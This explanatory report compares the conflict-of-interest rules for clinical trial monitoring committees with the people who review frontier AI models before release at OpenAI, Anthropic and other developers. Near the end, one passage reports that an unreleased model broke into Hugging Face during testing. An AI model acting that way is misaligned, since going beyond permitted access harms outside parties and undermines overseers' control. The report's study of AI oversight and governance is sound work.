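# Company shares and safety review: AI developers' internal review bodies compared with clinical trial monitoring committees

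## What trial monitoring committees and AI safety review bodies do

A clinical trial tests a drug, vaccine or medical device on people, usually by giving it to one group of patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to another. In many large trials, a committee of experts reviews the results as they come in and advises on whether the trial should continue. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, do something loosely similar. Before a model is released, a person or group at the company reviews evidence of what it could do if misused or when acting on its own, and judges whether it is safe enough to release. Both kinds of reviewer see evidence that the public mostly cannot, about a product its maker wants to continue with. The US medicines regulator wants nobody on a trial committee to have a financial stake in the product's maker, whereas most reviewers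 at AI developers are employees who are paid partly in company shares.

### Watching a trial while it runs

Every trial has a sponsor, the company or agency that starts it and takes responsibility for it. Universities and government bodies can be sponsors, but for a new drug the sponsor is usually the manufacturer. Patients join over months or years, so interim data, the results from the patients treated so far, accumulate well before the trial ends. These data can mean very little when they are pooled. If elderly patients in a trial have 40 heart attacks in total, nobody can tell from that number whether the drug caused any of them, because elderly people have heart attacks anyway. Split by treatment group, the same 40 might be 31 among patients on the drug and 9 among the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024),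 a draft guidance for sponsors, that only this comparison can expose this sort of harm. Figures split in this way are called "unblinded" because in many trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment.

Someone therefore has to look at each group's results before the trial ends. In *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012), the biostatistician Susan Ellenberg gives the example of a trial that finished with 200 deaths in one group and five in the other. Critics would rightly ask why it had run so long, since the difference must have shown up far earlier and many of those patients need not have died.

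Checking interim results has risks, though. Early results fluctuate, so someone who checks them often enough will eventually see an apparent benefit even if the drug does nothing. Ellenberg writes that in the early days, investigators who routinely checked their own interim results often stopped the trial as soon as the difference reached nominal statistical significance, which made false positives more likely. Knowing the interim results can also bias decisions about the trial itself. Ellenberg imagines a heart failure drug trial whose organisers hear that a related drug has prolonged lives and consider making survival their main measure of success. If someone with a say in that decision already knows that survival looks good in their own trial, nobody can fully trust the change.

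The usual solution is to show the unblinded figures to a small group that isn't involved in running the trial, called a data monitoring committee (DMC) or data and safety monitoring board. Most members are clinicians who know the disease or people who know how trials work, and at least one should be a biostatistician. For unusually risky trials, the FDA suggests adding a medical ethicist. Meetings often have two parts. The sponsor's people can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and drop-outs. They then leave, and the members discuss the comparison between the groups with only the statistician who prepared it in the room.

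The committee usually recommends that the trial continue as designed. It can also advise the sponsor to stop because the product is hurting people, because it is working so clearly that further testing is hard to justify, or because the trial has almost no chance of success even if it runs to the end, which is called futility. Alternatively, the committee can recommend pausing enrolment until some uncertainty clears up, or changing the trial, for example by lowering the dose, tightening the rules on who may join, or giving current participants a new warning.

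According to the FDA, it is usually appropriate to require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. The sponsor and the committee agree on statistical criteria in advance, but members treat these as guidelines, and Ellenberg concedes that what counts as definitive evidence is "inherently subjective". If a member's private interests affect the outcome, they probably do so when the member decides what to recommend based on the data.

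A DMC is separate from the sponsor but still depends on it. The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually picks the members, and the sponsor pays them. The committee can only make recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial. Even if the members are impeccable, the company making that decision may have a great deal of money at stake. Ignoring the committee's advice is awkward, though, because others may hear of it. The FDA asks sponsors to report every DMC recommendation that concerns the product's safety, and if the sponsor concludes that the product may well have caused an unexpected rise in serious harms, the law requires it to report that finding.

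Before 1967, a trial's investigators or funders typically monitored the results themselves, without accepted numerical criteria, and the figures were often widely known. In May of that year, an outside advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed, in what became known as the Greenberg Report, that a formal committee review a trial's data as they accumulated. The FDA recounts the reasoning in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the guidance that the 2024 draft is meant to replace. Someone had to monitor the data for the patients' sake, but people closely involved in designing and running a trial might not be fully objective about them, so outside experts should take part. The FDA words this more strongly in the 2024 draft, where insiders "could not be expected" to be fully objective. The committees mostly served government-funded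 trials at first and became common in industry only from the 1990s. The original concern therefore seems to have been closeness to the work, with share ownership a later one. An employee who reviews their own company's AI model is close to the work in this way whether or not they own shares.

### Deciding whether to release a model

An AI developer has no comparison group like the one in a clinical trial. Before releasing a model, it has to work out what the model can do, whether those abilities could contribute to serious harm, and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can then release the model, hold it back, or restrict its release, for example to vetted users.

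OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out its version of this process in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company tracks three kinds of ability: helping people to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, including the model's own improvement. It focuses on harms amounting to at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

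OpenAI's reviewers get most of their evidence from two documents. The Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests, which have preset scores that suggest a threshold may have been crossed. If the reviewers find these results inconclusive, they can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attempt by human experts to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, or a laboratory study by an outside evaluator. The Safeguards Report describes the ways harm could occur, the protections against each, how effective those protections are and how much risk remains. The reviewers may also ask an independent expert for an opinion. They can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The reviewers only advise, as a trial monitoring committee does, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive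 names makes the decision.

The two kinds of body differ more in who prepares their evidence. The FDA prefers that the statistician who prepares unblinded figures for a trial's data monitoring committee be independent of the sponsor. OpenAI compiles the reports for its own reviewers, although these may draw on outside testing.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead organises its review around a Risk Report, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires every three to six months. The policy also requires a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. Anthropic's own specialists draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues, and usually from some trusted outsiders. The report covers the threats the company considered, the test results and the protections in place, and explains whether the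 benefits justify the remaining risk. A DMC also weighs benefit against risk, but it can measure both from the trial's data. The benefits of releasing an AI model are much harder to measure, so a reviewer has more freedom in deciding how much they count.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model gives some idea of how much judgement safety review involves. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had Critical cyber abilities, and it paused work and slowed the model down, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 1 September, after further tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. Given the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later,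 OpenAI published the model's public safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which included outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

For more than three weeks, OpenAI had to act on evidence that suggested a danger but did not establish it. The company leaned towards caution, and it writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has done the same with other models, treating a threshold as crossed when it could not rule that out. This resembles the lopsided burden of proof in clinical trials. A pause also delays the developer's product, and a less cautious group could have looked at the same early tests and kept going.

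A review body is any person or group at an AI developer that judges whether a model is safe enough to deploy, or advises on that judgement. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders, receives the two reports and recommends safeguards. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), drawn from the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, oversees safety decisions across the company. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of staff who approves risk assessments and deployment decisions together with the chief executive. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes Anthropic describing the trust's arrangements as designed to insulate the trustees from financial interest in the company.

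### Having a stake in the answer

Suppose a couple hire a surveyor to check a house for damp, and the seller has promised the surveyor a commission if the sale goes through. The survey may be honest, but the couple can't tell, and most people in their position would want a different surveyor.

The FDA wants trial sponsors to check candidates for monitoring committees for two kinds of conflict of interest. A financial conflict is a financial interest that the trial's outcome could substantially affect. An intellectual conflict is a view about the treatment under test so strong that the person may be unable to read the data objectively, even with no financial stake in the outcome.

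The obvious financial interest for a reviewer at an AI developer is equity, which includes shares, options (the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now) and similar claims on the company's value, whether bought or received as pay. Equity granted as pay normally vests, meaning that the employee gains full ownership in stages. Someone who receives 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years and leaves after two would typically keep 2,000 and lose the rest. An employee with unvested equity therefore has a financial interest in staying employed as well as in the share price.

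Medicine tries to keep people with a stake in the outcome off its monitoring committees, while AI developers staff their reviews largely with people who have one. This difference alone does not show that the AI reviews are worse. Ellenberg points out that owning a company's stock does not mean a person will put the company ahead of the patients, though she adds that nobody can prove it either way. She also sees a drawback to strict rules, because the more an expert knows about a field, the more likely they are to have ties to companies working in it. That drawback may be greater in frontier AI, where the people who know an unreleased model best mostly work for the company that built it. The open questions are whether owning shares changes what reviewers decide and, if it does, how much a developer could gain by making the holdings public, keeping shareholders out of the decision, buying out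 their stake, or giving seats to outsiders.

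## What the trial rules forbid, and how firmly

Medicines regulators in the United States and Europe advise sponsors to keep people with a financial stake in a trial off its monitoring committee. They are less clear about particular ties. For example, the FDA doesn't specify whether owning a few thousand dollars of shares should rule someone out. A US research institute that does set a figure would probably let that person serve. Nearly all the rules are recommendations, so a sponsor can usually depart from them without breaking the law.

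### How much force the rules have

The FDA guidance now in force dates from 2006. It does not bind sponsors, who may take a different approach that satisfies the underlying laws and regulations. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidances means something is recommended but not required.

Most trials don't legally need a monitoring committee. FDA regulations require one only for certain emergency research, where patients may be unable to consent because, for example, they are unconscious. An ethics board can approve such a trial without every patient's consent only if, among other conditions, the sponsor sets up an independent committee.

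The 2024 text is still a draft. The FDA describes it on its website as neither final nor in effect, and no final version appears in the agency's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which runs to 20 October 2026. Two Advarra executives nevertheless urge sponsors, in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026), to start revising their committees' rules before the FDA finishes. Advarra sells monitoring committee services, so it stands to gain if sponsors take the advice.

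Sponsors have practical reasons to follow even non-binding advice. A company runs a large trial to win approval for a product, and the FDA will judge the results. The FDA may ask for the committee's charter (its written rules) well before anyone analyses interim data, and for its meeting records after the trial ends. The FDA considers a trial's conclusions more credible when the committee is independent. A sponsor that appoints one of its own shareholders to the committee therefore risks making an expensive trial less credible, although the FDA sets no specific penalty for this.

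European assessors can also check for conflicts of interest. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Data Monitoring Committees* (2005), a committee's working procedures should include a declaration of its members' possible conflicts. A company that later submits the trial to regulators should include those procedures and all the committee's reports. The agency's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) supplements the guideline but does not replace it.

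The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the US National Institutes of Health, oversees trials itself and has the firmest arrangement. Its conflict-of-interest policy for its own monitoring committees (NIAID, 2015) requires members to certify whether they have a conflict, and a director at the institute decides whether it disqualifies them. The policy covers far fewer trials than the FDA's advice does, but a public official applies it to each member individually.

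### Shares, fees and salaries

In 2006 the FDA recommended that committee members "generally have no" ongoing financial relationship with a trial's commercial sponsor, apart from their pay for serving. In its 2024 draft, the FDA wrote that members "should have no" such relationship. This is still a recommendation, because the FDA uses "should" for advice rather than requirements. But the draft drops "generally", which had given sponsors some room to argue for exceptions.

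The FDA has also cut a passage describing independence as a continuum and conceding that committees are rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor, but sponsors would still choose and pay the members. Elsewhere in the draft, the FDA asks that members have no "significant" financial connection to the sponsor. A sponsor could cite that word to defend a trivial tie, even though the draft's section on conflicts makes no allowance for one. The final version may resolve this inconsistency.

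Neither FDA text mentions shares in its advice on conflicts, and neither gives a dollar limit. Owning shares seems to count as an ongoing financial relationship, because a shareholder has a continuing claim on the company. But the FDA also describes a financial conflict as an interest that the trial's outcome could substantially affect, and by that test the type of company matters a great deal. Suppose a doctor owns $10,000 of shares in a start-up with a single drug. If the trial fails and the shares fall 80%, the doctor loses $8,000. If another doctor owns the same amount in a large manufacturer and its shares fall 3%, the loss is $300. Both doctors have an ongoing relationship with the sponsor, but it's hard to say that the trial's outcome substantially affects the second doctor's interest.

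Shares also create a problem that a fixed fee does not, because committee members see results that could move the share price, and a member who owns shares could trade on those results. The FDA notes a related problem for the sponsor, which may avoid "securities issues" if an independent committee keeps it unaware of the interim results.

The European Medicines Agency's rule is simpler and appears stricter. Candidates for a monitoring committee should have no financial interest in the study's outcome, and the agency makes no exception for small interests. But it accepts that complete independence from the sponsor isn't always possible.

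Under NIAID's rules, a member has a financial conflict if they hold financial or equity interests of more than $5,000 in any organisation whose study is under review. The limit also applies to interests held by a spouse, dependent children, other members of the household and relatives the member is close to. A member who exceeds the limit must declare the interest, but isn't automatically disqualified. The director decides whether the interest compromises the member's judgement or could appear to. NIAID also counts owning patents or other rights in the product as a conflict, with no minimum value.

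These rules cover consulting and speaking fees less clearly than shares. Someone who has a current consulting contract with the sponsor, or regularly gives paid talks for it, has an ongoing financial relationship with it. But both FDA texts use the word "ongoing", so a consultant could end a contract in May and join the committee in June, perhaps hoping to return to consulting afterwards. The FDA's 2024 draft partly closes this gap by advising against any other professional or financial relationship that could influence, or appear to influence, a member's objectivity. The sponsor usually decides which relationships those are.

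The European wording has a different gap, because the European Medicines Agency doesn't explain whether the hope of future work counts as an interest in the outcome. A fee for a talk last year is the same whether the drug works or not, so strictly speaking it gives the speaker no such interest, but a regular speaker might expect many more invitations if the drug reaches the market. NIAID would treat an expert adviser to the sponsor as having a professional conflict whatever the adviser earned.

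The easiest case is the sponsor's employees, who would be unsuitable even if they owned no shares. The European Medicines Agency calls it obvious that they should not serve, since they have an interest in how the trial turns out. The FDA doesn't single employees out but reaches the same result, because a salary is an ongoing financial relationship.

The FDA's advice on financial relationships covers only commercial sponsors. A professor whose laboratory depends on government grants could therefore sit on the committee for a government-funded trial. In 2006 the FDA acknowledged that government sponsors can face different conflicts than companies do, and it generally accepts committees that follow the funding agency's own policies.

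### Roles in the trial, rival companies and strong opinions

Some of the rules are not about money. The FDA recommends that a trial's investigators, the doctors who enrol and treat its patients, stay off its committee because of what they would learn there. An investigator who knew that the drug seemed to be failing might recruit fewer patients or watch the existing ones more closely. Either change could distort the trial, even if the investigator was honest.

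The FDA goes further in the 2024 draft, which says members should have no other role in conducting the trial. It considers them independent only if they also had no role in designing the trial or in deciding whether a patient's illness meets its definition of, for example, a heart attack. The European Medicines Agency likewise excludes anyone involved in conducting the trial, whether or not the sponsor employs them. It also treats a plan to list committee members as authors on the published results as a non-financial conflict. Members who expect to publish may find it harder to recommend stopping early if that would leave little to report.

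The FDA is more flexible about the statistician who prepares the unblinded figures. It discourages sponsors from giving this job to an employee, but accepts this if secure procedures keep the results from everyone else at the company. It also notes that an outside statistician under contract to the sponsor may feel some of the same pressures as an employee. The FDA may be more flexible here because the statistician presents the figures but has no vote.

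The FDA's position has changed most on ties to competitors. Its 2006 advice on financial relationships mentioned only the sponsor. A large holding in a rival company might still have counted as a conflict, because the trial's outcome could affect the holding's value, but the sponsor had to work that out for itself. Under the 2024 draft, members should also have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor's direct competitors. A direct competitor is a company sponsoring a trial of a product that competes, or would compete, with the one under test, so the advice covers companies whose rival drug isn't on the market yet.

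The draft doesn't explain this addition, but there are two likely reasons. Someone with a stake in a rival drug, such as a competitor's consultant, gains if this one fails, and might be too quick to recommend stopping the trial of a useful drug. They would also see confidential results that the rival company would want. A sponsor's shareholder might instead endanger patients by letting the trial of a harmful drug continue.

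The draft is harder to apply to people who serve on several monitoring committees. Read literally, it rules out a statistician who is paid to sit on a rival company's committee, because the payments are an ongoing financial relationship with a direct competitor. Yet in its advice on charters, the FDA asks only for a procedure to identify and consider service on committees for competing products, which suggests that such service can be acceptable. The 2006 guidance was clearer, since it only required the sponsor to disclose the other committee. The European Medicines Agency is also clear, but it treats serving at the same time on a committee for a different sponsor's trial in the same disease area as a conflict that sponsors should avoid.

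Strong prior views about a treatment are the hardest conflict to regulate. In 2006 the FDA warned that people known to hold them "may therefore not be optimal" members. In its 2024 draft, it calls such people "usually not appropriate". The European Medicines Agency does not mention prior views. NIAID leaves them out of its three main types of conflict, though members can declare an "other" conflict on its form. This reticence is understandable. A sponsor can ask for a list of shareholdings, but nobody can easily say how strong an opinion must be to distort someone's reading of the data. A specialist with no opinion about a treatment may also know little about it.

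### Screening three candidates

In 2006, the FDA set out a four-step procedure for handling conflicts of interest. The sponsor assesses each candidate's potential conflicts, then keeps anyone with a serious conflict off the committee. A candidate with a lesser tie can serve if the sponsor does not think it would impede their objectivity, but the sponsor should tell all the members about the tie. Finally, the sponsor should identify and disclose any other committee a member serves on for the same product, a related one or a competing one. The procedure does not include telling patients or the public.

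The FDA no longer spells out these steps in its 2024 draft. It instead asks that the charter include procedures for assessing conflicts and for adding or removing members, including how the sponsor will notify the FDA of such changes and explain them. The draft drops the instruction to tell fellow members about minor conflicts. This is consistent with the stricter wording elsewhere, since members without financial ties have none to disclose. But if sponsors keep making exceptions, the other members might know less about those exceptions than they do now.

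The idea of settling such matters in a charter dates back to at least 2005, when the DAMOCLES Study Group reported in *A proposed charter for clinical trial data monitoring committees* a consensus that committee members, investigators and sponsors could usefully agree on many things in advance. Agreeing beforehand is particularly valuable for conflicts of interest, because once a committee has seen worrying results, any attempt to remove a member will look like an attempt to change the recommendation.

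To see how much the wording matters, suppose a company is planning a trial of a new heart drug and considering three cardiologists for the committee. One owns $3,000 of the company's shares. Another earns $12,000 a year giving talks for the company and has more booked. The third is an investigator who will treat patients in the trial and has no financial tie to the company. The table shows how each would probably fare. The last column applies if NIAID is overseeing the trial.

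| Candidate | FDA, 2006 | FDA, 2024 draft | European Medicines Agency | NIAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder ($3,000) | Normally excluded, but the sponsor could make an exception and tell the other members | Excluded, unless the sponsor argues that the tie is not "significant" | Excluded | Below the $5,000 limit, so probably eligible |
| Paid speaker ($12,000 a year) | Normally excluded | Excluded | Probably excluded, if hopes of future fees count as an interest in the outcome | Probably over the limit, so the director decides |
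| Investigator in the trial | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The rules differ most in how they treat the shareholder. If the trial failed and the share price fell by 10%, this person would lose $300, and few people would expect that to sway a cardiologist's view of whether patients were dying. A sponsor following the 2006 guidance could reasonably treat the holding as minor and disclose it. NIAID wouldn't count it as a financial conflict, although if the shareholder's spouse owned another $6,000 of the shares, the director would have to rule on it. A fixed limit like this is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for the person's wealth or how much the price might move. The European rule needs no such limit because it excludes anyone who owns even a single share.

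If the cardiologist cancelled the remaining paid talks before joining the committee, the financial relationship would have ended, and the sponsor could argue that the 2006 guidance was no longer an obstacle to the appointment. Under the 2024 draft, the sponsor would still have to consider whether years of payments could influence the cardiologist, or appear to.

Every text bars the investigator from the monitoring committee, though the investigator is the only one of the three with no money at stake. The agencies disagree about how much stock a committee member may own, but they agree that someone involved in the trial shouldn't also judge its interim results.

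NIAID differs from the regulators in who does the screening. Under the FDA's advice, the sponsor vets the candidates, so the company with the most to gain from the trial decides which conflicts are serious. This is one reason some critics want to take selection away from sponsors. At NIAID the director decides, and members must recertify their status before each meeting, which should catch someone who buys shares or takes on consulting work during the trial. The director can also make a person with a conflict a consultant to the committee, who offers expert comments but has no vote, an option the FDA's procedure lacks.

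### The shortage of experts without ties

The main objection to strict rules, which Ellenberg raised, is that the most knowledgeable experts are also the most likely to have ties to companies. The FDA accepts this point in both texts and warns sponsors against defining independence too narrowly. A committee without those experts might miss a danger or be alarmed by something harmless.

The problem should be worst in rare diseases, which the FDA lists among the areas where sponsors now use monitoring committees for their specialised expertise. If only 40 doctors in the world know a genetic disorder well, and 25 of them are treating patients in the trial while another ten consult for the sponsor, five are left. The draft's rule on competitors could remove three more if a rival company developing its own treatment has hired them as advisers. Under the 2006 guidance, a committee can have as few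 as three members, one of whom would normally be a statistician. The sponsor could therefore fill the seats only if both remaining doctors agreed to serve and neither owned shares in the company.

The FDA lets insiders inform the committee without joining it. In the open sessions, the sponsor's staff and the trial's investigators can share relevant results from other studies, and they may know things about the trial that the members don't. The FDA gives the example of unexpected difficulties in collecting certain data, which could make those data less reliable than they appear.

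This works well for knowledge about how the trial is running. It helps much less with the hardest judgements, because the insiders have to leave before the committee compares the treatment groups. If several patients on the drug develop liver problems, an insider with specialist knowledge might recognise a known complication of the disease, but can only offer general advice without seeing the figures. In 2006 the FDA acknowledged that insiders could contribute valuable perspectives in these discussions. It advised against letting them into closed sessions, but recommended that if sponsors did so anyway, the committee members should have the option of meeting alone. In its 2024 draft, the FDA simply asks sponsors to keep insiders out.

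In 2006 the FDA preferred to combine open sessions with independent members who already knew the drug, the disease and the trial very well. That is sensible where such people exist, but the objection is that some fields have hardly any. NIAID's non-voting consultant seems better suited to those fields, since a specialist with a conflict of interest can advise the committee directly while others make the recommendation. The institute's policy does not specify whether the consultant may see the unblinded results. Without them, the consultant would have little advantage over an insider at an open session.

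The word "ongoing" also makes the shortage less severe than it first appears. In the rare-disease example, any of the ten doctors who consult for the sponsor would become easier to appoint under the FDA's advice if they gave up their contracts. Resolving the conflict would be harder for the 25 investigators, who would have to stop treating their patients in the trial and would still have helped to run it.

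## Who reviews models at AI developers, tested against the trial rules

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who review a new model and the people who decide whether to release it are all company staff. None of them would belong on a clinical trial's monitoring committee, because the advice of the FDA and the European Medicines Agency rules out a sponsor's employees, whether or not they own shares. Each company has a board or trust that can intervene, but an ordinary release doesn't need its consent. Anthropic has a written rule on conflicts of interest, but it covers outside reviewers, who usually give their verdict after the company has made its decision.

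### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed. The framework doesn't name the members or specify how many there are.

Trial sponsors also pick their own advisers, so this alone doesn't set OpenAI apart. But a professor on a trial committee has a job elsewhere, while a SAG member who recommends delaying a model is advising the head of the company that employs them. That person can also drop them from the group within a year. Removing someone from a trial committee is more visible, since under the 2024 draft the FDA would learn of it.

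The SAG approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. It also settles whether a borderline model falls under the framework and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. But it only advises on the release itself. The chief executive or the designated person can accept any remaining risk and decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the SAG cannot "filibuster". The SSC can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

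If the SAG found a model's safeguards inadequate and the chief executive released the model anyway, OpenAI would have a record of the group's reasoning, and employees could ask for a summary of its recommendation. The company promises to publish its reasons for a major release, but not to disclose that it overruled the group. In a trial, the FDA would at least expect to be told of the committee's recommendation.

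The board's power to reverse a decision is hard to judge from the text alone. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The causes remain contested, and a dispute over a single release might go differently, but a director who wanted to block a launch that staff and investors were counting on would probably remember what happened to those directors.

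OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, does not change these roles. For EU purposes, it adds oversight by the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. Neither framework contains a conflict-of-interest rule for the SAG's members or for the outside experts it consults. Under either framework, the SAG could seek an opinion on a biological risk from a virologist who already did paid consulting for OpenAI.

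Some of this may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to early findings about Astra's cyber abilities and to an incident in which another unreleased model, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

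According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses these risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Whichever account is right, management can reorganise the staff whose reports the SAG relies on. A drug company that uses an independent statistician has less freedom to do this.

### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

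Anthropic has no standing group that corresponds to the SAG. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, the chief executive and the RSO receive the Risk Report and the comments on it. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead. Anthropic then promptly shares their decision, the report and the internal feedback with its board and the LTBT, so the directors and trustees normally see the decision after management has made it.

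The post of RSO has existed since the first version of the policy in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The RSO must be a member of staff. The policy doesn't name the current RSO, specify who makes the appointment, or bar the RSO from having another job at the company.

The RSO proposes changes to the policy, interprets it when the wording is unclear, approves decisions under it, checks major contracts against it and receives reports that someone has broken it. In a clinical trial, the sponsor, the monitoring committee and the regulator would share these duties. Anthropic has some protections against a bad RSO. Staff can report violations to someone else, including an executive who doesn't answer to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO's own conduct must reach at least one board member. At least 200 employees also see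 the full Risk Report. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though it doesn't assess whether the decisions were right.

The policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. A natural reading is that both must approve, which would give the RSO a veto. That would be more power than any SAG member or trial committee has, since they can only advise. But the veto would be weaker if the chief executive could replace the RSO.

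Anthropic requires more approvals when its case for going ahead relies heavily on a marginal risk analysis, which is an argument based on what other developers are doing. The board and the LTBT must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. For example, if a new model could help a criminal group plan cyberattacks, but two rivals already sold models about as useful for this, Anthropic might argue that its own release would add little to the danger.

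The extra step makes sense because every developer can use this argument at once. Each of three companies could point to the other two and release a model that none of them would otherwise have considered safe. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to confirm the rival's release rigorously, conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival, but it wouldn't specifically need the board's approval.

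The weak point in Anthropic's rule is the phrase "major role". A Risk Report could mention competitors in passing and rest its conclusion on the company's own safeguards, and the policy doesn't assign anyone outside management to decide whether the comparison mattered. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, similarly asks who makes sure that the company obtains the approvals it needs before proceeding. Sharma also asks how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement, and suggests recording who overrode any pause, and why, before the release.

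The board isn't entirely separate from management either. In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic went public, the board had six directors and a vacant seat, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Two were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected one director and the LTBT had elected three. In a tie, the chief executive had the deciding vote. If the three directors elected by the trust had opposed a Risk Report and the other three had supported it, he could have broken the tie in favour of a report he had already approved, though the trust would still have had to approve it separately. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes a structure in which the trust elects a majority of the full board, so an even split should be less likely once every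 seat is filled.

According to Sharma, the same filing describes two other groups. The Frontier Red Team tests models by trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and analyses each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee the models' security and safety.

Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rule applies to the outside organisations it asks to review a Risk Report. The organisation, the people who do the review and everyone above them in its reporting chain must have no financial interest in Anthropic. This is stricter than NIAID's $5,000 limit, because a single share held by a reviewer's boss would break the rule. The people involved must also have no close personal relationship with anyone who works at Anthropic, such as a relative, partner or housemate.

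Anthropic's general ban on conflicts of interest might also cover shares in a competitor, but it doesn't mention them. Someone with a large stake in OpenAI might gain from a damning report on Anthropic, and the FDA's 2024 draft would keep a person with a similar stake in a sponsor's competitor off a trial committee. Anthropic wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, and it warns against using teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation.

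These reviewers have little influence over the decision. Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if the trust asks for one or if two conditions are both met: a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and the published version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the RSO have normally approved the report. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and hopes to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

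### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other large developers have published less about who their reviewers are. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* listed three internal councils that might approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not name their members.

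In frameworks from the same month, Microsoft gave the final decision to the executive officers running its AI governance programme or their delegates, and Meta left the review to senior decision-makers. In August 2025, xAI said it intended to make individual "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. In 2025, all four companies' documents described a review that the company's own people controlled, and none had a rule on reviewers' shareholdings. Companies often revise these frameworks, so current arrangements may differ.

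### Each seat against the trial tests

The FDA's advice gives three things to check for each seat: stock in the company, other pay from it, and a role in the project under review. The table applies these checks to OpenAI and Anthropic, where the roles are clearest. "Unknown" means that the company documents described above don't give the answer, though a person's holdings may be public elsewhere, such as in a listed company's filings. Employment alone doesn't count as proof that someone owns stock.

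| Seat | Part in a release | Stock in the developer | Other pay from the developer | Role in the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SAG member | Recommends | Unknown | Yes, as company staff | Unknown, and no rule against it |
| OpenAI, chief executive | Decides, or names someone to decide | Unknown | Yes, as company staff | Yes, runs the company |
| OpenAI, SSC member | Oversees | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
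| OpenAI, outside expert | Advises the SAG if asked | Unknown, and no rule against it | Unknown, and no rule against it | Unknown, and no rule against it |
| Anthropic, chief executive | Decides with the RSO | Unknown | Yes, as company staff | Yes, runs the company |
| Anthropic, RSO | Decides with the chief executive | Unknown | Yes, as company staff | Unknown, and no rule against it |
| Anthropic, board member | Approves if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks | Unknown | Yes for the two executives, unknown for the rest | Yes for the two executives, unknown for the rest |
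| Anthropic, LTBT trustee | Approves if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks | None | Unknown | Independent of management |
| Anthropic, outside reviewer | Comments, usually after the decision | Forbidden | Must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies | No specific rule |

The entry for the trustees' stock comes from Anthropic's announcement of the economist Ben Bernanke's appointment to the trust (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic wrote there that the trustees hold no equity in the company.

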